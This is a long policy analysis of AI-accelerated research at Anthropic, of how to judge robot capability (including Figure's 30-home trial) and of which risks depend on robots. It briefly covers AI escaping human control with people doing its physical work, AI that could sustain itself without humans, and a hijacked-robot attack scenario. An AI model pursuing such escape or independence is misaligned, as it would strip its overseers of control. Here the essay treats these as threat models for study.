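In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had passed two, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what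 it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic said it had not relied on its observations of current models.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the observed data were already enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, calling it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the early warning threshold. The published data are inconclusive because the interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes two but also values well below it. It is also unclear whether AI has to account for the full doubling. If it does, METR's central figures put Anthropic just short, at 1.8.

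The policy does not require the company to settle this. A threshold that counts expected progress lets a developer act before the data are conclusive, which is sensible when the ability could shorten the time left to respond. But outsiders cannot check an expectation. Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have argued otherwise, but a company that wanted to delay could forecast slower progress under the same wording.

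Anthropic is much further from OpenAI's top threshold. One version of that threshold requires producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, while Anthropic, at twice its former pace, needs about half the time.

### Doubts about the estimate

METR depended on Anthropic, which had a lot at stake. The company was about to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to look fast to investors and slow to regulators. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

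None of this suggests that METR reached the answer it wanted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Conclusions people draw from private data are more credible when the data changed their minds than when it confirmed their earlier views.

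Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were still uncertain how to put it together. Mowshowitz also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If the evidence stayed confidential, lawmakers could read all of it without helping Anthropic's competitors.

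METR can call progress twice as fast only by assuming that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at the top as lower down. The objection that no measure of AI ability has equal steps matters a great deal here, because the threshold is a ratio of two speeds. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The index covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica doubts that the finding carries over neatly to more complex work.

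Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, could also explain the acceleration. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in April to them, not to AI doing research. This explanation is weaker for METR's comparison. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, so METR's earlier period already includes much of the gain from them, and Anthropic's recent progress is still faster.

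A bottleneck, most obviously computing power, could still stop the acceleration. Any limit from computing power already applied when METR measured a 1.9-fold speedup, so it did not prevent that gain. It could slow research more as AI gets faster. In the 100-day project, making AI ten times faster at its share of the work saved 81 days, and making it infinitely fast would save only nine more.

In Cotra's model, doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much output from each researcher. Ideas also get harder to find over time, so she puts the increase needed today at perhaps tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, but the agreement is weak evidence because the model is very rough and the poll of staff was informal. If labour matters less than computing power in her model, the required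 increase is even larger and harder to believe.

She warns in her subtitle that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Better models would speed up research, which would produce better models sooner. Whether that loop sustains itself depends on whether each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. One year of acceleration at one company is not enough evidence to settle that question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July note for METR by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, addresses it by discussing a paper that models the feedback. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

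### What METR thinks the models still cannot do

METR does not think AI can run frontier research alone. It reported that AI at Anthropic could not yet do major work on the central parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

In its June evaluation, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but it sometimes misread nuanced instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

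METR could not show this from the tasks alone, because they were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It also relied on the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, and said a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and data. By November there were newer models, but METR's researchers still found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

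These weaknesses are good evidence against full automation but much weaker evidence against acceleration. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR estimates that this has since happened, with people still choosing the questions and correcting the mistakes.

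## Measuring robots on physical tasks

Robots are harder to test than software agents. METR can run a software agent through 228 tasks several times each and have a program score the answers. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that robot tests need either large-scale simulation or real hardware, and that with real hardware somebody has to reset the scene between attempts. Large trials are therefore rare, and much of the public evidence about robots consists of videos that the robots' makers chose to release.

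### What a demonstration video leaves out

A video shows that a robot did something at least once, but it rarely shows how many attempts failed, how long the robot trained in that room, or whether AI was controlling it. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a launch event. According to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), it is pretty clear that people were steering them remotely (teleoperation). The event therefore gave good evidence about Tesla's hardware but very little about its software.

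Spectators are also poor judges of which tasks are hard for robots. At a 2026 competition in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's world record. But Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter that picking up a Coke can may be very difficult for a robot.

For Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, judged robots on reliability, speed, cost and transfer.

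Reliability covers both the success rate and what happens when the robot fails. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 successes in a row. Few demonstrations include close to that many trials, but a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help.

Robots usually take three to ten times as long as people. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day, but that is only 2.5 times an eight-hour shift. A robot that takes three times as long as a person would therefore do 83% of the person's daily work, and one that takes ten times as long would do 25%. Slowness matters less in a home, where the owner can go out while the robot works.

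Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000 and that of 1X's Neo at $20,000. According to Understanding AI, the price of a robot has historically been well under half the total cost of putting it to work. Rivière and Denain calculate that a household paying a cleaner $175 a week would recoup $20,000 in around two years. This assumes that the robot does all of the cleaner's work, which no current robot could do.

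Videos show transfer less well than any other criterion. A robot may cope with a new room but not with a new object, or with a new object but not with a familiar one in an unusual state, such as a dishwasher that is already nearly full. Pete Florence, who runs the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding AI that new backgrounds are basically "solved", at least for his company. He was less sure that a robot that had learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip could do the same with one that has buckles. Rivière and Denain advise assuming no transfer unless a company has explicitly shown it.

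### Fourteen tasks on five stages

Rivière and Denain picked 14 tasks and rated the best robot of any shape on each. They left out robots that follow a script.

| Stage | What robots have shown | Tasks, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Fragments of the task | Cook simple meals; assemble IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects such as keys; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
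| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sort packages on a conveyor belt; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | Carry a person through a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work with proven economic value | Pick and place varied items in a warehouse; manoeuvre underwater |

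The warehouse robots succeed partly because companies can arrange the warehouse around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks objects as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It works in a zone without people and calls for help in the rare cases it cannot handle. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes, needs an employee to bring it to the right container. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that reliability in such warehouses is above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% matters to the owner because it reduces calls for help from ten to one per 1,000 picks.

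Robots are better at navigation than at handling objects because small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also does not require a robot to control how hard it presses on anything. This is why robots can inspect pipes deep underwater, where people can hardly work, but struggle in an ordinary kitchen.

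Cooking has none of these advantages, because kitchens differ, mistakes such as burning a sauce cannot be undone, and the worst failures are dangerous. Furniture assembly requires tools, parts of many shapes and a long plan in which each step depends on the one before. In the closest demonstration, a robot from the University of California, Berkeley positioned one type of plank, and a person drove all the screws.

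The ratings also depend on how the two researchers defined each task. Their cooking task includes learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Chefs already use a pair of robotic arms called Zippy to cook meat on a griddle, so a ministry interested in grill cooks would have to rate robots higher than the table does. The upper stages measure commercial use as well as ability, and a robot that is good enough for a job may stay in the lab because it costs too much.

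### Robotaxis

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a good demonstration into a service. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence. A year later Ford announced it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. By late summer 2026 Waymo was running robotaxis in 11 cities, according to Understanding AI, but nobody could yet buy a fully self-driving car.

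Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in the areas where they operate. The technology has met a demanding standard on particular streets, so an assessor who quotes the safety record should always say where it applies.

Much of the delay comes from rare situations. Suppose a car cannot handle something that happens once in 100,000 miles. A 100-mile demonstration has about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, while a fleet that drives a million miles a week would encounter it about ten times a week. Legal resistance and the work of buying and maintaining a fleet have also slowed Waymo down.

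The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, whom the newsletter quotes, think robots that handle objects are now roughly where self-driving cars were in 2015. The comparison may be too pessimistic for factories, where a clumsy robot is less likely than a car to kill someone and companies can put it behind a fence, as Agility Robotics does with its humanoids. Legs make homes harder, because a legged robot usually falls over if its motors stop. 1X will exclude families with young children from its home trials this year.

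Some faults also appear only after long use. A few of Agility's robots began to collapse when they crouched. Better AI would not have prevented this, because the cause was a circuit board in the leg that had flexed over thousands of steps until a cable came loose.

### Figure's trial in 30 homes

Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model is one of the few large public trials of transfer. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced in September 2026 that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing tasks there "without any new training". The robots tidied toys, folded towels and made beds, 140 times each.

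Figure's main experiment compared two versions of the model that learned the three tasks from the same data. One learned them from scratch, while the other had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. Park (2026) gives the counts in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean account of the trial.

| Task | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
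|---|---|---|---|
| Make the bed | Both pillows and both corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, but its own counts come to 8.3%. Robots got no credit for completing part of a task, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Trials also had time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

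Figure calls the result "zero-shot", which here refers only to the homes and objects. The robots had never seen these rooms, toys, towels or sheets. An AI model and then a person checked the training data for overlaps. But the robots had practised all three tasks elsewhere, and Figure used a separately tuned version of the model for each task, so the trial doesn't show that one robot can do whatever the owner asks in an unfamiliar house.

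The toy task also has the lowest total success rate because it has more parts, not because handling toys is the robot's weakest skill. If the robot was equally likely to succeed on every item within a task, 40% over about 14 toys means roughly 94% per toy, while 62% over four towels means 89% per towel.

This also helps in comparing Figure's robot with a rival's. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics responded to the trial by writing that useful work takes both generalisation and reliability, and his company reports that its own robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), warns that the two rates are not comparable, because each Figure trial involved four towels. Per item, Figure's success rate is about 89%, compared with 62% per trial. This narrows the gap with Sunday's 99%, but still means roughly twelve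 times as many failures.

Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics executive, went further and called the results proof that robots trained to imitate people cannot generalise. That is too harsh, because it requires a system to work every time, a standard few people would meet. Success rose almost sevenfold when Index was the only thing that changed, so the robots clearly used something they learned from the recordings in rooms they had never entered.

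The experiment can't show that Index is better than other ways of pretraining a robot, because the comparison model had no pretraining. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a model that had already learned from images and text. Figure does say that Helix 2.5 needed half as much task data to match the success rate of a Helix 02 system, even though the Helix 02 system was tested in the place where it had trained.

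Figure also stresses that none of the three tasks makes up more than 1.9% of Index, but even a small share of Index can be a lot of data. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. At 1.9%, a task such as bed-making would add more than 900 hours a day, before Figure filters out poor recordings.

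The biggest reservation is that Figure ran the test itself. It chose the tasks, the homes and the rules, and it had a $39 billion valuation to defend. Figure did publish its failures and about four hours of footage, and 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind, so this is far better evidence than the usual video. But according to the same article, rented homes may not reproduce the mess of daily life, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable stuck in the sofa. 极客公园 thought the homes still looked like 30 well-lit showrooms. The robots were also slow. In one clip, folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

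With 420 trials, the 56% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way from chance alone. The true margin is probably wider, because trials in the same home are not independent.

### From one task to ten

Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market. Even 90% is low for a robot that has to get through a list of chores while nobody is home. If each task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing *n* tasks in a row is *p*^*n*. At 56%, the chance for ten tasks is

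0.56^10 ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%.

To finish all ten with 90% probability, the robot needs a success rate per task of

0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.99, or about 99%.

Failures would have to fall from 44% of attempts to about 1%, a reduction by a factor of roughly 42.

These calculations assume that every home is equally hard. Suppose the robot succeeded 95% of the time in half the homes and 17% of the time in the rest. The average would still be 56%, but a robot in an easy home would finish ten tasks in a row about 60% of the time. A company could then sell to the easy homes first, much as Waymo opened in certain cities. An assessor should therefore ask for separate results for each home.

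Retrying would also help. If a robot noticed each failure and its attempts were independent, six tries per task would raise its success rate above 99%. In practice, the obstacle that caused the first failure, such as a low bed against a wall, will often cause another, and some failures, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone.

Figure's approach is to train on more data. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest, and found that each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. Extrapolating from the three smaller amounts gave the error for the largest almost exactly. But this error doesn't measure how often the robot fails in a home, and Figure reported home trials only with and without Index, so we can't tell how much each doubling improves performance there.

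爱范儿 reports that Figure wants to expand its data collection a hundredfold. If the data set grew by the same factor, it would double between six and seven times, and each doubling would have to eliminate about 43% of the remaining failures to bring the failure rate down to 1%. That is possible, but nothing Figure has published shows that it will happen.

### Physical Intelligence, and what robot benchmarks add

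In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old, such as opening doors or making a peanut butter sandwich. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of them. This was a real achievement and came sooner than Holson expected. But the robots succeeded only 52% of the time, and on almost all the tasks they took four to ten times as long as a person. They also needed training on each task. To learn to turn a sock inside out, the model trained on 176 examples, or about eight hours of data, which staff recorded by controlling the robot.

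Physical Intelligence later reported that its π0.7 model folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones. The model had used the industrial arms for other jobs but had no examples of them folding anything. Transfer between robots matters because most robot models work well only on the hardware they trained on, according to *RDT2*, so every new machine tends to need its own data.

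In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers. Customers upload their own data, adapt a model to their task and run it on their robots (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). This should produce evidence from many workplaces, but it also confirms that the models still need the customer's data before they are useful. Two weeks later Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) quoted the company as saying that real-world applications of robots "are not easy".

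Some competitors claim to need hardly any data. Generalist announced in August that its latest model could learn a new task from one human demonstration, and Skild AI later made a similar claim for tasks of up to ten minutes. Longer tasks pose a separate problem. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's most recent model can store at most 15 minutes of what it has done, while installing a kitchen takes hours.

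Théophile Gervet, the president of Genesis AI, expects general-purpose AI models to take over robots' long-term planning. Anthropic has tested a similar setup, in which such models supervise a trained robot-arm controller. With older models supervising, the controller lost most of its performance. With the best current models, it performs almost as well as it does alone. These models can help with tasks the controller fails at alone, but they still make it slightly worse at tasks it already does well. Progress in language models is therefore starting to help robots, though less than the models' scores on computer work might suggest.

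Benchmarks would make these companies' claims easier to compare. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, tracks two that run in simulation. RLBench gives a robot arm short tasks at a table, such as opening a drawer. BEHAVIOR-1K contains 1,000 household activities that can involve moving around a home and handling many objects in the right order. A robot can do well on the short tasks and still fail at most of the household activities, because one failed step can spoil a long activity.

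*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported in April that the AI Index found robots still fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) accordingly describes AI's move into physical spaces as "still early". The 88% rate and Figure's 44% failure rate don't show that robots halved their failures in five months, because Figure chose three tasks and trained for each of them.

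RoboArena instead ranks robot models by tournament. Volunteers run two models on the same task and judge which did better, and the results determine each model's Elo rating, as in chess. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this method because it needs fewer expensive trials. But the ranking doesn't show how far robots are from a given capability level, since even the top-rated model may still fail half the time. Some teams have also gamed the ranking by volunteering as judges and then leaving many of their assigned comparisons unfinished.

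### Why robots can learn to walk in simulation

Figure trained its robot's balance controller only in simulation, using more than 200,000 virtual environments at once, according to *Introducing Helix 02*. Even if each ran no faster than real time, an hour of training would give the controller about 23 years of practice.

This works for walking because the simulator only has to match the weights of the robot's parts, the strength of its motors and the friction of the ground. Engineers can vary all of these at random during training, so that the real robot is like one more variation. Brian Machado, the chief executive of Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most work because "the floor doesn't do anything."

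A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently when a hand closes on them. A slight error in the simulated friction or stiffness can determine whether the object stays in the hand or slips out, so a robot trained in simulation may learn the wrong grip. Researchers call this mismatch the simulation-to-reality gap.

Developers have therefore relied mostly on people to show robots how to handle objects. RDT2 collected more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held device, a large amount for the field. Figure's 200,000 environments would produce as many hours of walking practice in three minutes. This difference explains much of why robots could perform acrobatics before they could clear a table.

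Simulation has some use for teaching robots to handle objects. Skild AI trains its models on huge numbers of simulated robots of different shapes. But the most striking ability Rivière and Denain credit to the company's robots is that they keep going with jammed motors or missing limbs, which again mainly involves controlling the body rather than handling objects.

### Whether robots need a sense of touch

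If simulation can't supply the practice, the obvious alternative is to film people doing the tasks, as Figure does. Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, thinks this will fail because video doesn't capture what the hand feels. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes for investment with companies building humanoids.

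He argues that when computers learned to recognise speech, label images and write text from vast amounts of data, engineers already knew how to capture the right signal and prepare it for the learning system. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out long before which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has done this for touch, and there is no standard way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back.

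Touch also conveys a lot of information. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and needed four times as long.

Brooks concluded that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. He pointed to Holson's 15 challenges, which had just come out, to show how much robots could not do.

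Holson designed the challenges to require more than cameras and simple grippers, and he thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would take a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using vision alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do, and that more demonstrations were apparently enough.

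This refutes the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that robots cannot do such things without touch, but not a weaker version. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, but slowly and after many failed attempts. Robots that succeed 52% of the time at a fraction of human speed are similarly slow and unreliable. Touch may matter less for whether a robot can do a task than for whether it can do it quickly and nearly every time, as most jobs require.

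Helix 2.5 does little to settle the question. It shows that recordings of people can greatly improve a robot's performance in new homes. But Holson had already explained, in a passage Brooks quotes, why a robot without touch can fold towels. The forces are small, a pinch holds the cloth, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Picking up toys and straightening a duvet are similarly forgiving.

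Figure seems to expect touch to matter, since its current robot has fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. But contributors to Index, the robot's largest source of training data, mostly supply video, which doesn't record what those sensors measure.

A better test would train the same robot twice, once with touch data and once without, on jobs where people depend on their fingertips, such as buttoning a shirt or separating two sheets of paper. If the version without touch also reached 99% as the number of demonstrations grew, Brooks would be wrong that robots need touch data. If it levelled off well below that while the version with touch kept improving, companies that rely on video would have to start collecting touch data, which hardly anyone yet knows how to record.

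## Which policy concerns depend on robots

Figure's robots failed at 44% of their household chores in unfamiliar homes. That is some reassurance for a ministry worried about cleaners' jobs, but not for an agency worried about cyberattacks, which don't require robots. An assessor can judge whether a concern depends on robots by asking what physical work the harm requires and whether people could do that work instead.

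| Concern | Physical ability it requires | Is a large robot gap a reason for calm? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Almost none | No |
| Automated AI research | Almost none, while people build and maintain the data centres | No |
| Biological weapons | Laboratory work, which people can do | No, except for attacks that involve no people |
| Autonomous weapons and hijacked vehicles | Navigation and target recognition, with little dexterity | Hardly |
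| AI that escapes human control | Little, if people do the physical work for it | Only partly |
| Replacing manual labour | General physical skill at a competitive price; less for driving or warehouse work | Yes, for most jobs |
| An AI-run economy that could do without people | General physical skill, including repair, in a great many machines | Yes, for now |
| Accidents with everyday robots | No more than present robots have | No, since clumsy robots cause accidents |

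Cyberattack and automated research clearly don't depend on robots. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack without a body, and Anthropic's progress sped up while people still built and ran the data centres. Whether most of the other concerns depend on robots is open to dispute.

### Weapons and human hands

Making a biological weapon takes skilled laboratory work, and a novice with perfect written instructions may still ruin a culture. This risk depends little on the state of robotics, because the novice does the physical work. An AI that watches and corrects the novice could make a difference. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, is the more sceptical of the two, yet he thinks a whole society could in theory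 run this way a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost. An AI that could direct a society this way could probably talk someone through a laboratory procedure. Robots become necessary only if nobody is there to do the work, a case that OpenAI's Critical level for biology also covers.

Using robots as weapons takes even less dexterity. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), describes what an attacker could do with hijacked robots. Most of its examples involve only movement, such as cars that cause collisions and drones that crash into crowds. In one of the worst, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads to the emergency services. About a million people live or work in the area. More robots would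 therefore increase the harm a cyberattack could do, even if none of them could do dexterous work.

Vermeer and colleagues leave out weapons that states build for themselves, but the same reasoning applies. An attacking drone has to navigate, which robots already do fairly well, and recognise a target. An attack can also succeed with unreliable drones. If each of ten drones had a 30% chance of reaching its target, independently of the others, at least one would get through 97% of the time. Jamming might stop all ten at once, so the real figure could be much lower. A military that wants to spare civilians needs far better target recognition than one that does not, but this depends on perception and judgement, and tests of housework would not measure progress on it.

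### Robots that build robots

Manual labour and an economy without people do depend on general physical skill, so for these it matters how fast the robot gap could close. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, argue that once AI can do cognitive work, physical production will speed up in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, who become more productive. This requires no better robots. Davidson and Hadshar argue that it could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If that took three years, output would double about every 11 months.
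2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar think current physical technology would be enough for this if AI did all the cognitive work.
3. Manufacturing becomes far faster, eventually with machines that build things atom by atom. In a later podcast, Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling times of a week, along with the limits that natural resources would set. Those limits would matter soon, because thirty weekly doublings multiply output by about a billion.

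In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy of robots building robots could grow. Today, a country that builds many more factories runs out of people to staff them, so it consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Binder finds that if the country could also manufacture robot workers, it could put nearly all its output into expansion, and output would double roughly every year. Allowing for construction delays, output would still double in well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

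These rates apply to an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total output to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four years. Binder expects robot production to grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

Binder has good answers to the objection that materials would run out. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even if it became ten times as costly, it would take up about 9%. Oil is the exception, and an economy that also did not burn coal and gas would have to rely on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. Binder estimates that this would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

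His answer on tasks that resist automation is weaker. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose work a machine took over could move to the remaining tasks. But those workers would have to be in the right place and have the right training. Lee points out that if robots can do only 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone has to be in Chile to do the rest.

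The price of robots is less of an obstacle than it looks. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. This assumes the robot works as fast as a person. Robots are currently three to ten times slower, so it would take 18 to 60 weeks, or longer once repairs are included. Many factory owners would still accept that.

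The calculation assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Binder's best evidence is that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades, including surgery and underwater construction. Amputees farm and weld with a hook made of two rigid fingers, which suggests that an intelligent operator can do a lot with a crude hand. This does not fully answer Brooks's point about touch, because an amputee can feel the pull of the cable that closes the hook. Factories could also avoid much of the problem by changing the work to suit the machine. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that advanced manufacturing does not need humanoid robots at all.

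If Binder is roughly right, the consequences go well beyond jobs, because a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could become industrially dominant even if it lost the race to AGI.

### Whether automated research would close the robot gap

Cotra argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that automating AI research would speed up robotics. She expects that within about four years AI will contribute more to AI research than all human researchers do, and that a year later it will do the research better without them. The resulting systems would probably need orders of magnitude less data to learn a new skill, including how to control a robot. The main tasks left would then be building enough machines and deploying AI in enough places.

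There is some early evidence for this. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind used its general model Gemini 4 Argon as a simulation engine, which helped speed up development of a robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5. In Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold*, Anthony Aguirre judges it 85% likely that AI will reach human level at physical interaction by combining techniques researchers already know. That is one person's estimate, but if it is right, automated researchers would mostly have to do engineering rather than make a fundamental discovery.

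Some steps in developing robots take time however clever the researcher is. Google itself still cites the need for substantial physical data, and *Open questions in physical AI safety* points out that simulators give only estimates. Testing for wear is even harder to speed up. Under normal conditions, an engineer has to run a joint nonstop for nearly 14 months to learn whether it lasts 10,000 hours. A thousand robots could log the same total in ten hours, but none would have run long enough to show the effects of long use. Engineers can shorten such tests by running parts harder than normal, but they may miss faults that appear only in ordinary use.

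Production takes time too. Lee expects 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid with all the abilities of a person and 100 million or a billion affordable ones. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts humanoid shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected 82,000 or so in 2026. If shipments doubled every year after 2026, manufacturers would have built 100 million humanoids in about ten years and a billion in about thirteen. If shipments kept growing 33-fold every two years, as projected for 2024 to 2026, manufacturers would reach 100 million in about four years, but growing that fast is much harder from a few million than from a few thousand.

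Suppose that, at today's pace, developing robots good enough to replace most manual workers would take ten years of research, and building enough of them would take another ten. If AI made the research ten times faster, the wait would fall from 20 years to 11. So automated research could quickly produce one robot as capable as a person, but such robots would still be years from doing most manual work. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* similarly argues, about jobs in general, that nothing companies achieve in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

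This could go wrong if companies build millions of capable bodies before they have good software to run them, because much of the wait for production will already be over when the software arrives. Vermeer and colleagues warn that an update could then put millions of robots under an adversary's control. A useful update could likewise reach millions of robots at once. This isn't yet the situation, because most of the roughly five million industrial robots now in use are single-purpose machines that no update will turn into cleaners. A labour ministry should still track how many general-purpose robots are in use as well as how good they are.

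### AI that could do without people

Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as a population of AI systems, together with its chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

The two disagree mainly about whether robots are held back by their AI or their hardware. Cotra thinks it is mainly the AI, which companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks robots' hands, balance and durability are also far behind, and that a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth buying. He also says that much industrial knowledge isn't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving its machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity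 might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AI might skip robots and invent small biological machines that copy themselves.

On present evidence, Lee has the stronger argument about robots. Cotra's ten-year forecast has to cover mines, power grids and chip factories as well as AI laboratories. Sidewalk delivery robots worked well when Lee saw them six years earlier, but they are still not everywhere, which makes her forecast harder to believe. The timing of her other route, through biological machines, is much harder to predict.

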